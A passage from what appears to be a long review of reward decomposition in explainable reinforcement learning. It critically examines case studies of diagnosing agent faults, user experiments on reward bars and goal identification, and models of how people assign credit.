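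The other two agents, which had the same kind of network and the same rewards, learned to land. This is good evidence that the learning rule caused the failure, but it does not establish the explanation about penalties. Removing the fuel cost and checking whether the HRA agent still crashed would test that explanation, but the team reports no such test.

Fuel doesn't fit the explanation well. HRA's fuel estimate assumes that after the current step the agent will minimize fuel use, which means doing nothing. A correct estimate would therefore include no later fuel penalties for the agent to avoid by crashing. The fuel bar would show only the penalty for firing the engine once.

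### Penalties with positive values

The team also noticed that the HRA agent had huge positive values for some components that they described as always negative, such as the speed penalty. They traced this to Adam, an algorithm that updates a network's weights and adapts the size of each update. Early in training, Adam could push some estimates slightly above zero. These estimates were then used in the training targets for other states, where the error could grow.

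This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The discount factor was 0.99, so if a penalty's highest estimate is +1, the next target can be at most 0.99. If the values were stored in a table, the error would slowly shrink. It can grow only if something pushes estimates above their targets, such as an optimiser that overshoots or a network in which raising the value of one state also raises others. Training the same agent with a different optimiser would help separate these causes, but the paper reports no such comparison.

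How the game calculates the speed reward also matters, because a positive forecast may be correct if the lander is rewarded for slowing down. MacGlashan and colleagues list only the crash penalty and the two fuel costs as never positive.

The positive values also affect how we read the HRA agent's crash. An RDX shows only differences, so an advantage of 5 on speed could come from values of −1 and −6 or from values of 90 and 85. In the second case, the agent isn't avoiding a penalty, because it expects a larger reward that doesn't exist. A developer therefore needs to see the component values as well as the differences.

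MacGlashan and colleagues found a similar error in their own agent, whose crash values drifted above and below zero after it had learned to land. The problem was worst when they cut the agent's memory from a million stored steps to 20,000. They kept the values negative by capping the training target for crashes at zero and penalising positive predictions, but this did not change how well the agent learned to play. A readout can reveal an error that has little effect on behaviour. Non-experts may also be able to spot such errors, since some lay participants in a controlled experiment noticed a value error.

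### Could simpler checks have found the same faults?

Juozapaitis and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, only their approach could reveal that shaping dominated the agent's decisions.

The easiest alternative is to log each reward component separately during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, describes a model whose reward for correct formatting rose while its accuracy stayed flat. A developer can see this by plotting both. But a log shows only which rewards an agent collects, and even a large reward may have no effect on the agent's choices.

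A developer could also retrain the agent without a component. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) compares a model trained on the full reward with one trained on little more than the quality of the final search. The second model scored higher on the search reward but produced worse rankings of games. In Lunar Lander, a developer could remove the shaping and see whether the agent still learned to land. Each test takes another full training run, and the result may be hard to interpret. An agent without shaping might fail because it rarely reaches the pad by chance, and we would learn little from that about how the original agent makes decisions.

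The closest substitute for decomposed values is to simulate both actions from the state near the pad and compare the average rewards of each kind, much as *TalkToAgent* does for an agent that has learned only the total. But decomposed values are faster to read, and only they can reveal errors in the agent's own forecast for a component. The team's claim that the error would otherwise be hard to notice is therefore more convincing for the positive penalty values.

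These findings show that a readout can reveal a fault. To know how often it does, we would need the number of charts the team examined and how many of them suggested faults that weren't there. Case reports rarely include this information, partly because researchers have little reason to write about uninformative charts. We would also need other developers to look for the same faults without the charts.

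### Testing a repair

A diagnosis is more convincing if the developer repairs the suspected fault and measures the result. MacGlashan and colleagues did this with SAC-D, their version of the soft actor-critic algorithm. SAC-D has a policy separate from its critic, but training adjusts the policy directly towards actions to which the critic assigns higher values. The component values are therefore more closely tied to the agent's choices than they would be if the policy were trained on observed returns.

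In Lunar Lander, developers compared the predicted landing reward with the reward the agent later received. The two matched well until the lander was on the ground, when the prediction went flat. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the reward. The agent's observations don't change during this time, so it can't tell how soon the reward will come.

The team added an input that counts the time since the lander stopped moving. They trained one value network with this input and one without on 2,000 recorded games, then tested both on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. The new input cut the typical error from 5.61 points to 1.05 and raised the correlation between predicted and actual rewards from 0.52 to nearly 1. This confirms the diagnosis, although the team tested only the predictions, not whether the agent landed better.

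Their other main example was a two-legged robot that had to walk over obstacles. Early in training, it often stood still. To find out why, the team calculated the influence of each reward component, meaning how much removing that component would change the direction in which training pushes the action. The penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward, so they suspected it was discouraging the robot from trying to walk.

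They then reduced the weight of the falling penalty to 0.01 and gradually raised it back to nearly 1 over about a million training steps. In ten trials, the robot made significantly more forward progress early in training than it did with a constant penalty. This result is stronger evidence than a chart alone, but a developer who saw the robot standing still might have tried a smaller falling penalty without looking at the decomposed values. The team also notes that SAC-D eventually learned good policies for both tasks without these repairs.

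Because the Q-value is a sum, removing a component changes the slope of the total by that component's slope. Influence therefore measures how strongly a component pulls on the action, but not whether the chosen action favors that component. If only two components depend on the action, their slopes are equal and opposite at the best compromise, so each has half the influence.

Separate values also let a developer change an agent's priorities directly. *Strategy Masking* (2025) gives each component a weight that a developer can adjust during or after training. But the component values still predict outcomes under the policy the agent learned. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that changing the weights doesn't show what to expect once the agent learns a new policy for those weights.

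Learning the extra values also has drawbacks. A simple version of SAC-D performed worse than the original algorithm. The version that matched the original overall used a method for balancing conflicts between components, which cut training speed on the walking task from 174 steps per second to 26.

### Wireless networks, robots and water tanks

Most applications have not tested a repair. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*, Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues (2024) studied a simulated wireless network in which agents set the data rates for virtual reality, augmented reality and cloud gaming. The reward had components for delay, successful packet delivery and data rate. Packet delivery had the highest average Q-value in nearly every case, so the team concluded that it contributed most to the agents' decisions.

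A high Q-value isn't good evidence that a component influences the agent's choice. With the team's discount factor of 0.99, a component that gave a reward of 1 at every step would have a Q-value of 100 for every action and no effect on the choice. The team also compared actions, using an adapted RDX that subtracts the average value of the higher or lower settings from the component's highest value. The result can't be negative, whatever the agents have learned, yet the team took positive results as a sign that the agents had chosen well. An empty MSX means that the chosen action had no disadvantages to outweigh, but the team read it as meaning that all components were equally important. The best agents had about 68% less packet loss than a standard method, but this doesn't validate the explanations.

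*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied reward decomposition to a simulated robot arm that had to pick up coloured cubes and leave bowls alone, and to a simulated drone that had to land on flat, coloured surfaces. Each action was a whole movement, such as picking up the object at a certain point. This makes the explanations easier to follow, because a small movement to the left could be the start of several different plans.

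Over ten runs, the arm made the best choice 90.9% of the time, compared with 87.6% for ordinary Q-learning. The team took this as some assurance that the explanations were reliable, and otherwise evaluated them with examples. They did not report using the explanations to find any faults or testing them with users.

One of their examples contains an error. The arm chose a blue cube with a colour value of 0.557 and a shape value of 0.516 over another blue cube with values of 0.577 and 0.426. The chosen cube's shape value is 0.09 higher, but the printed RDX, which the team gave to ChatGPT, lists it as 0.09 lower. ChatGPT still answered sensibly when asked why the arm chose that cube, because it relied on the totals. A program could catch such mistakes by checking that the differences between the components add up to the difference between the totals.

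For the four-tank controller, *TalkToAgent* chose the right kind of explanation for up to 97.5% of 90 example questions. The paper evaluated the explanations themselves through examples, without a user study. The researchers later corrected an error in the tool that ranks the controller's inputs. The correction changed the numbers slightly, but they say it did not change their main conclusions.

In one example, the water level in the first tank briefly moved away from its target, and a user asked why the controller didn't do the opposite. The system simulated the opposite action, which gave worse control overall, so the odd behaviour was probably a sensible compromise. However, according to the paper's main text, the opposite action immediately eased the problem in the first tank and made it worse in the second, whereas the system's written answer describes it as destabilising both.

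## Controlled experiments: can people predict the agent better?

A developer who finds a fault with the help of a chart might have found it anyway, so researchers have to compare people who see the chart with people who don't. Six experiments in four papers have tested readouts of expected reward, mostly on people who know little about AI, and the results look contradictory. Reward bars, which show one bar per reward component, helped people judge which rewards an agent gives the most weight to, but didn't reliably help them predict its next move. Lists of expected rewards by time step clearly helped people recognise only one of four goals.

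### What a prediction test can ask

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compare several ways to test whether an explanation helps someone understand an agent. For the robot in the corridor, the questions might be:

| Test | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will the robot pick up the key or leave it? | Can be easy to guess, and one action reveals little about a long task |
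| Sub-goal | Is it heading for the key or the door? | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Goal | Does it earn reward for opening doors or for collecting litter? | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Counterfactual | What change to the room would make it leave the key? | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |

A preference question, such as whether the robot cares more about the door or the litter, is a simpler relative of the goal question.

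Each test has to exclude explanations that contain its answer, since anyone can predict the next action from an explanation that names it. Gyevnar and Towers raise this problem for next actions and goals. An explanation can also leave out the answer but make it very easy to work out, so the problem is a matter of degree.

The number of possible answers also matters. A score of 45% is worse than guessing if there are two options and much better than guessing if there are four.

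### Predicting the next move

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues ran the experiment in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* with 124 people at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, although 78% of participants had spent at least ten hours playing strategy games. Participants watched an agent play a simple game in which its tank had to attack one of four objects each turn. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

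A control group saw only the game and the score. Another group also saw reward bars, one for each of six kinds of reward. A third saw saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input that most affect the agent's output, and a fourth saw both.

At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack before they saw its choice and the explanation for their group. So they had to learn from the charts for earlier decisions how the agent values things, and then apply this to a new map.

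Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved during the session. On two decisions, all four groups did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. In both cases, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. On four other decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without an explanation.

The most promising result for the reward bars came from a decision in which the agent attacked an enemy instead of saving a friend. Only 19 people predicted this, and 13 of them had seen the bars. But about half of all participants saw the bars, so chance could easily produce this split. Anderson and colleagues reported no overall test of prediction accuracy because they thought combining such different situations would cancel out the effects. That is reasonable in exploratory work, but with 14 decisions and four groups, some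 group will do well on some decision by chance.

The explanations helped more with participants' descriptions of the agent. At the end of the session, everyone described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the answers. People who had seen both bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the control group (p = .005), but people who had seen only one of the two did not. When the researchers compared everyone who had seen bars with everyone who hadn't, the difference was significant (p = .012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not (p = .086).

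The scoring may have favoured people who saw the reward bars. Participants gained marks for writing that the agent maximises its score, and 36 of the 46 who wrote this had seen the bars. The researchers had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so some participants may have repeated what they had heard. The researchers also assigned whole sessions rather than individuals to each condition, but analysed the participants as if they were independent. If people in the same session tended to score similarly, the p-values are too small.

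*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, 2026) found that describing an algorithm well and predicting it well usually go together, so it may seem odd that people could describe the agent better without predicting it better. Among the 1,250 participants, those whose understanding fully matched the algorithm predicted its behaviour correctly 97.5% of the time. Participants rarely had difficulty applying a correct understanding, but only 11% had one that matched closely. Another 8% got at least 80% of their predictions right with a mostly or entirely wrong understanding.

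The descriptions in the strategy game were probably true but too general. Almost every reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise its future score, and knowing this doesn't help anyone predict which of four objects it will attack.

### A fear the agent never acts on

The reward bars were most useful for revealing a fault that nobody could have seen in the game. The agent appeared to attack friends only when it had no alternative, yet it often predicted large penalties for damaging friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. Eight participants noticed this overestimate, all of whom had seen reward bars.

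Anderson and colleagues traced the fear to decomposed SARSA, the algorithm that trained the agent. As in the two-exit example, the algorithm's estimates included the effects of random exploration during training, so its estimates for attacking enemies included some of the penalty for accidental attacks on friends later in the game.

Suppose one object in four is a friend. An agent that explores on 10% of its turns will attack that friend by accident 2.5% of the time. This agent began training by exploring on 90% of its turns, when the figure would have been 22.5%, and its network may still have predicted some of the penalties from that early period. When participants watched it play, exploration was off and the accidents had stopped, but the bars still included the penalties. Training with drQ should avoid this.

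About 60 people saw the bars, so roughly one in eight mentioned the fault. Others may have noticed it without writing it down, since the question asked only how the agent made decisions. The participant with the highest-scoring description based an explanation on the fault, saying that the agent had come to see its own destruction as a benefit because a longer life would force it to attack its allies. This could well be correct, since the agent acts on its estimates whether or not they are accurate.

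### Judging what an agent prefers

Reward bars did much better when researchers asked about preferences. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) ran two online experiments, one with a simulated motorway and one with *Ms. Pac-Man*. After excluding people who failed an attention check or answered too quickly, they analysed data from 127 and 159 participants, respectively.

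The researchers trained several agents with different priorities for each game. One motorway agent, for example, earned 8 points for speed, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for driving in the right-hand lane. Participants looked at several situations from an agent's play and judged which of two rewards the agent gave higher priority, or whether it gave both the same priority. Random guessing would therefore be right a third of the time.

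Half the participants saw reward bars. The researchers also varied the situations, showing some participants typical moments and others moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS, a method for finding states where the choice of action greatly affects the expected reward.

Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both games, with p-values between .014 and .018 on the motorway and below .001 in *Ms. Pac-Man*. HIGHLIGHTS improved accuracy only in *Ms. Pac-Man*, and only for people without bars. One motorway agent preferred speed to changing lanes by 8 points to 5. For this agent, people with bars chose correctly 44% of the time with typical moments and 55% with HIGHLIGHTS, compared with 18% and 26% for people without bars.

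People with bars saw still images, because the bars change from moment to moment, while people without bars watched short videos. The bars group did better despite seeing less of the agent's behaviour, though the still images may have been easier to interpret than the videos.

Even with the bars, people did no better than guessing at recognising one *Ms. Pac-Man* agent's preference for eating ghosts over ordinary pills. The agent's Q-values were only slightly higher for ghosts, and no group recognised the preference more than 31% of the time.

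Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, added videos of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Each video shows the agent's car after its chosen action, and a red rectangle shows where the car would be after its second-best action. Both then follow the agent's policy for seven steps, so viewers can compare the outcomes.

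In one experiment, 115 people each saw a single kind of explanation. In another, 49 people saw all three kinds, always ending with the combination. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Explanation | 115 participants | 49 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary videos only | 31% | not tested |
| Videos of alternative outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Both bars and alternative outcomes | 64% | 63% |

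Chance was probably 33%, though the paper doesn't state it. The paper describes the results for bars alone and videos alone as better than random, which would be false if there were only two possible answers. The questions also have nearly the same wording as those in the earlier experiment, which offered three. At that level, people who saw only ordinary videos did no better than guessing.

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both experiments. The evidence for bars alone is weaker, because the paper reports no test comparing the 45% with the 31% for ordinary videos.

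It is unclear whether the videos caused the improvement in the group that saw the combination. People who saw only bars got a chart for the agent's chosen action, while those who saw the combination also got bars for the alternative action, which let them make the kind of comparison an RDX is meant to support. The extra bars could account for some or all of the improvement. Testing a group that saw both sets of bars but no video would settle this.

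### Bars that show rewards the agent never collects

The agents in these preference experiments learned their component values with HRA, in which each component's estimate assumes that the agent will pursue that component alone. Septon and colleagues say that they update each component's output individually. Amitai and colleagues don't describe their update, but they probably trained their agents the same way, since they cite HRA, use the same software and give their three agents the same rewards as three of the earlier motorway agents.

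Participants were therefore reading forecasts that could be badly wrong, although this may have made the questions easier. One agent in both papers earns 8 for driving in the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speed. Suppose the road is empty, the discount factor is 0.9 and the car can earn the speed reward at every step. Leaving the right-hand lane for one step would cost 8 and earn at most 6 for the two lane changes, so the car stays where it is. Its bars for staying would be:

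| Reward | HRA | drQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand lane | 80 | 80 |
| Changing lanes | 27 | 0 |
| Speed | 10 | 10 |

The drQ bars are correct because the car never changes lanes. The HRA bar of 27 assumes that the car will change lanes at every opportunity after this step.

Suppose a participant has to say whether the agent cares more about changing lanes or about speed. The researchers base the correct answer on the reward settings, which favor changing lanes by 3 to 1. A participant would get this right from the HRA bars but wrong from the accurate drQ bars. If asked instead whether the car will soon change lanes, the participant would be misled by the HRA bars but not by the drQ bars.

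Septon and colleagues write that the component values reflect the agent's true decision-making policy. The values drive the agent's choices, but they may not accurately predict the rewards it will collect. These experiments therefore show that people can read an agent's priorities from reward bars, but they don't show that the bars give people accurate expectations about its behaviour.

In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the correct answers were even closer to what the bars display. An agent's priorities don't follow directly from the reward for each item, because a maze contains far more ordinary pills than power pills. The researchers therefore determined the priorities by watching each agent's actions and Q-values over several games. The bars show Q-values, so participants who saw them had a sample of the evidence the researchers had used.

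### Recognising an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, set a harder problem. They trained four agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man*, each with a different reward. One earned 1 point for every dot it ate, another earned 1 point for every energy pill or ghost, and a third earned 0.5 for every step it survived. The last lost 0.5 for every step it survived, so its goal was to die quickly.

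One hundred people recruited online saw a moment from the game and an explanation of the agent's decision, then chose the agent's goal from the four descriptions. Guessing would give 25%. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
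| TRD summary of expected rewards over 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The TRD summary described the size and frequency of the expected rewards in words and also showed them in a chart. Most of its advantage came from the agent whose goal was to die. Participants recognised that agent 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards and could be identified by a minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30%. With 300 answers, a result that close to the 25% expected from guessing could be luck.

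In principle, a TRD list could also distinguish these three goals. It should show the same small reward at every step for an agent whose goal is to survive, larger rewards with gaps between them for one that eats dots, and less frequent rewards for one that hunts ghosts. But to use these patterns, participants had to remember how each goal earns reward and imagine the resulting chart. Several said they found the explanations or the task confusing, and Towers and colleagues acknowledge that better instructions might have helped.

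Videos may have worked better because people are used to inferring goals from behaviour. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) analysed 363 written explanations from people learning how a robot behaves, and found that they commonly reasoned about costs and trade-offs in the environment, as if trying to work out the robot's reward function. A video lets people reason this way directly, whereas a TRD chart gives them the expected rewards and leaves them to imagine the behaviour.

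Even so, participants who watched the videos got almost half the answers wrong. They recognised the agent that hunted ghosts 69.3% of the time but the one that ate dots only 40.5% of the time, and they often confused it with the ghost-hunting agent.

The experiment had no group that saw no explanation, although Gyevnar and Towers recommend one. The 25% score expected from random guessing isn't a perfect substitute, because people may favour some answers. When participants saw only a description of the next action, they chose survival 144 times out of 400 and hunting ghosts 59 times. A habit of choosing survival would raise the score for that goal even if the explanation were useless.

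### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | Question | Chance | Without readout | With readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 124 | Which of four objects will the agent attack? | 25% | Varied by decision | No consistent gain |
| Septon and colleagues, motorway | 127 | Which of two rewards does it prefer, or neither? | 33% | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Septon and colleagues, *Ms. Pac-Man* | 159 | Same | 33% | Lower | Significantly higher |
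| Amitai and colleagues | 115 | Same, probably | Probably 33% | 31% | Bars 45%, with alternative outcomes 64% |
| Amitai and colleagues | 49 | Same, probably | Probably 33% | Not tested | Bars 48%, with alternative outcomes 63% |
| Towers and colleagues | 100 | Which of four goals does it have? | 25% | Not tested | TRD 34.9% |

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that some tasks left participants more to work out for themselves than others. To answer a preference question, they could often just compare the heights of two bars. To recognise a goal, they had to connect a series of numbers with a kind of play. To predict the next attack, they had to work out how the agent would value four objects on a map without having a chart for it.

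The experiments also differed in their games, agents and ways of recruiting people. Participants in the preference experiments could look at the explanation while answering, whereas those in the strategy game had to rely on what they remembered from earlier decisions. None of the six experiments isolated the effect of the question, which would require showing everyone the same bars for the same agent and asking some people about its preferences and others about its next action.

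A more recent experiment fits the same pattern, although it didn't test a readout of value or credit. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) explained the behavior of robot teams to 21 people. One kind of explanation lists the tasks that the robots will or may do after a given task, and the matching question asks what they will do next. Participants answered more questions correctly with the paper's explanations than with an older kind, by more than two standard deviations for every type of question. Effects that large are rare in research on people, but they are less surprising if the explanation almost contains the answer.

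The same caution applies to the human study in *ReShap* (2026), which gives people a readable version of an agent's policy and asks them to work out the agent's action. This measures whether people can follow the policy when they can see it, which is useful to know, but it doesn't measure how well they would predict the agent without it.

An easy question can still be useful. If the bars correctly show whether a car values speed over safety, a developer can predict its behaviour from them with little thought. But the motorway charts couldn't have shown this, because they had bars only for the three positive rewards and none for the crash penalty.

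### When more explanation helps

The experiments also give conflicting evidence on whether more information helps people. In the strategy game, people who saw both bars and saliency maps wrote the best descriptions, but on three of the 14 decisions they made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. On one of these, people in the control group correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Some people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen and predicted incorrectly.

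At every decision, people with both explanations also took longer than the control group's time plus the extra time for bars alone and for maps alone. They had eight minutes for most decisions and ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together.

In the motorway experiments, by contrast, the combination of bars and videos gave the best results. Both described the same choice, so each could help people interpret the other. A participant could see a tall bar for lane changes and then watch the car change lanes. In the strategy game, each reward bar had its own set of five saliency maps, so people had far more to look through and less guidance about which parts mattered.

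Anderson and colleagues suggest giving explanations on demand, so that people who can already predict an easy decision don't have to read anything. This could reduce overload, but it relies on people knowing when they need help.

### Confidence is a poor guide

People often don't know when they need help. In the goal experiment, participants said they were confident or very confident in 54% of their answers, but only 38% of those answers were correct. Excluding the training videos, 29% of these confident answers were correct, barely better than guessing.

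Higher confidence went with higher accuracy only for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for unconfident answers to 60% for very confident ones. The exception was five very unconfident answers, four of which were correct. For TRD, very confident participants were right 35.5% of the time, about the same as everyone else. For descriptions of the next action, very confident participants were right only 20.8% of the time.

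Participants' ratings did not match their accuracy. They gave TRD the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding, although it came second for accuracy. They felt they understood the descriptions of the next action almost as well as the videos, but they recognised the goal 28.7% of the time with the descriptions and 53.0% with the videos. A company that chose an explanation by asking users how well they understood it could easily choose one from which they learn almost nothing about the agent's goal.

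Participants' satisfaction and preferences did not match their accuracy. In the motorway experiment, Septon and colleagues found no difference in confidence or satisfaction between the groups, even though reward bars had improved accuracy. In the experiment with 115 people, the group that saw only ordinary videos gave the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, but did no better than guessing. The differences in ratings between groups weren't significant. When 49 people tried all three explanations, 26 ranked the combination last, despite answering more questions correctly with it.

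For this reason, Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation instead of relying on whether they like it. They add that answers to questions about understanding can depend on the wording and on who takes part, which makes results harder to reproduce. They would still ask such questions, because people may refuse to use an explanation they dislike, and someone who confidently holds a false belief about an agent may be worse off than someone with no explanation.

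In a small study with experts, *CausalXRL* (2026) found that people who saw a diagram of the causes behind an agent's decision answered all eight questions about its behaviour correctly, and did better than people without the diagram. They also rated the diagrams highly for trust. Trust and accuracy went together in this study, but the motorway and goal experiments show that we can't assume they always will.

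### Tests closer to an overseer's work

Besides predicting an agent, overseers may have to work with it or repair it, and an explanation that improves predictions might not help with either. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) studied people playing a game with an agent and compared those who received explanations with those who didn't. The average score was 114 with explanations and 125 without. The difference wasn't significant (p = .136), so the explanations may have had no effect, but there was no sign that they improved the score. Players with explanations seemed to improve faster from one session to the next, though this difference wasn't significant either (p = .087).

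Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose judging explanations by whether they help someone repair a broken agent. The researchers would plant a fault, such as a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, which makes an agent settle for small treasures nearby. A language model that writes code would then try to fix the agent with the help of one explanation method, such as reward decomposition. The score for each attempt is:

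score = (performance after repair − performance when broken) / (performance without the fault − performance when broken)

A complete repair scores 1, and no improvement scores 0. To measure what the explanation adds, the researchers would subtract the score the same language model gets without it. This comparison matters because a capable programmer might find the wrong discount factor just by reading the code. Rachum and colleagues also predict that some explanations will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. They have published only the design so far, and they acknowledge that an explanation useful to a language model may not be useful to a person.

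Researchers could also test how much a readout's accuracy matters to the people who use it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes such an experiment for a program that sorts graphs into two classes. Participants predict the program's answer using a heatmap meant to mark the important part of each graph, and the researchers vary how much of the heatmap is correct, from 55% to 100%. A similar experiment could give some people HRA bars and others drQ bars for the same car, then ask them which rewards the car prefers and what it will do next. If the motorway example is typical, people with the HRA bars would do better on the first question and worse on the second.

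## Comparison with how people assign credit

People fill the gaps in a readout using their own sense of what deserves credit, so it matters how they assign credit and how differently the usual algorithms assign it.

### Learning several steps from one reward

Ordinary Q-learning passes a reward back only one step each time the agent succeeds. Some algorithms avoid this delay with an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent states and actions. When a reward arrives, the algorithm updates its value estimates for every action still in the trace, with the largest changes for the most recent actions.

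*One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* (Lehmann, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people learn with an eligibility trace. Participants moved through six states by choosing between two actions until they found a goal. Each state was a position on the screen for 22 people, a sound for 15 and a picture for 12. During the first round, the experimenters secretly decided what each action did, so that everyone reached the goal in three choices. In the second round, half the participants came back to the state two steps before the goal. An algorithm without a trace would have learned only about the last action before the goal, so it would choose at random in this state. Participants repeated their first-round action 85% of the time.

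Participants might have repeated their earlier choice out of habit. To check, the team had ten people return to the same state without a reward in between, and they repeated their choice only 56% of the time, consistent with chance (p = .45). In the main experiment, participants' pupils also widened more at that state after the reward than before it. This didn't happen when other people only watched the same sequences.

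The team then fitted eight algorithms to the choices people made over seven rounds. The four with some form of trace fitted best. In one of these, the trace kept between 69% and 96% of its strength at each step, depending on whether people saw positions, saw pictures or heard sounds. At those rates, ignoring discounting, the robot's first success would change its estimate for picking up the key by 23% to 85% as much as its estimate for pushing the door. The trace lasted about ten seconds, but the team couldn't tell from this experiment whether it faded with time or with the number of choices. Tartaglia, Clarke and Herzog (2017), in *What to Choose Next?*, had found that the trace fades with the number of decisions. The rate of fading is less clear, because an algorithm that remembers every action in a round fitted about as well as those with a fading trace.

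### Four models in a grid world

Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez (2023), in *Credit Assignment*, compared people with learning models on a longer task. Players explored an 11-by-11 grid that hid a few obstacles and four targets, worth different amounts on a scale of 0 to 100. They lost 1 point for each move and 5 for hitting an obstacle. A round ended when the player reached a target or after 31 moves, and each person played the same grid 40 times. In simple grids, the best target was one step further away than the nearest other target. In complex grids it was four steps further, which made the nearer target more tempting.

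In one experiment, 206 people saw the outline of the grid and their place in it. In the other, 194 people saw only the coordinates of their current cell, the number of steps so far and the result of the last move. This is roughly the information the models had.

Three of the models use instance-based learning, a theory in which people decide by recalling similar experiences. The model stores each move together with a result. To value a possible move, it averages the stored results:

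V = Σ_i p_i x_i

where x_i is a result and p_i is the probability of retrieving it. Recent and frequent experiences are easier to retrieve. Suppose moving right led to 60 points 90 moves ago and to 20 points ten moves ago. With the standard settings and no random noise, the recent result gets 96% of the weight, so the model values the move at about 22.

The three models differ in the result they store for each move. If a player reaches a target worth 60 on the tenth move, the equal-credit model stores 60 for all ten moves. The discounted model takes off 1% for each step before the end, so the first move gets 55. The temporal-difference model updates each move in the same way as Q-learning, which was the fourth model, so on the first success the 60 reaches only the last move.

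The table shows how often people and models found the best target, and how often they also took a shortest route to it.

| | Best target, simple | Best target, complex | Shortest route, simple | Shortest route, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, grid outline visible | 71% | 48% | 66% | 43% |
| People, one cell visible | 63% | 24% | 55% | 17% |
| Equal credit | 80% | 73% | 14% | 37% |
| Discounted credit | 79% | 67% | 18% | 42% |
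| Temporal difference | 68% | 62% | 49% | 44% |
| Q-learning | 67% | 61% | 46% | 40% |

### How close was the match?

Equal credit comes closest to people in only one of the eight comparisons these averages allow, the shortest route in complex grids when people saw one cell at a time. The averages therefore don't support Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that equal credit matches people best.

The evidence for equal credit comes from the learning curves. In simple grids, the equal-credit and discounted models improved at finding the best target much as people did. Q-learning and the temporal-difference model often found no target in the early rounds, but later caught up with people in simple grids and overtook them in complex ones. Part of that late advantage comes from the settings, because the researchers tuned these two models to find the best target as often as possible and left the other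 two at their standard values. The settings are less likely to explain the slow start, which remained, especially in simple grids, when the team fitted the models to the human results.

Equal credit fails badly on routes, probably largely because of its rule. When a round ends at a target, the model stores the target's value regardless of how many moves it took to get there, so a 30-move detour gets as much credit as a 10-move path. People evidently care about detours, since they took a shortest route more than half the time in simple grids.

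Complex decisions affected people more than the models, but the paper overstates this difference by reporting that complexity affected only people. People found the best target 23 or 39 percentage points less often in complex grids, depending on what they could see, while the models found it 6 to 12 points less often. In the paper's own tests, the drop was significant for every model except equal credit (p = .056), yet Nguyen and colleagues count sensitivity to complexity in favour of equal credit.

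Some of the gap between people and models has little to do with credit. People tended to set off in a straight line, which worked well in simple grids because the best target lay straight ahead, but complex grids had an obstacle in the way. In the last ten rounds of complex grids with one cell visible, people also took the nearest lesser target 28% of the time, while Q-learning and the temporal-difference model almost never did. Habits and limited exploration shape behaviour as much as credit does, so it's hard to infer a credit rule from behaviour alone. Nguyen and colleagues call for experiments that study credit more directly.

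The learning curves and the eligibility-trace experiment together make it fairly likely that people credit a whole series of actions after a single success. This makes learning fast, but it also credits actions that didn't contribute. In the robot's corridor, equal credit would reward collecting litter as much as picking up the key, and a fading trace would reward the last piece of litter more than the key. A person would probably avoid this mistake, because people know what keys are for. An agent that used the same rule without that knowledge could assign credit wrongly in a way that feels natural to the person reading its explanation.

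### What observers think a learning agent is doing

People also form ideas about an agent's learning just by watching it. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people as they watched a Q-learning agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. In a larger online study, 34 people watched one simulated robot learn to clean a room with Q-learning and another learn to push a box of medicine across a table with DDPG, an algorithm with a separate policy and critic.

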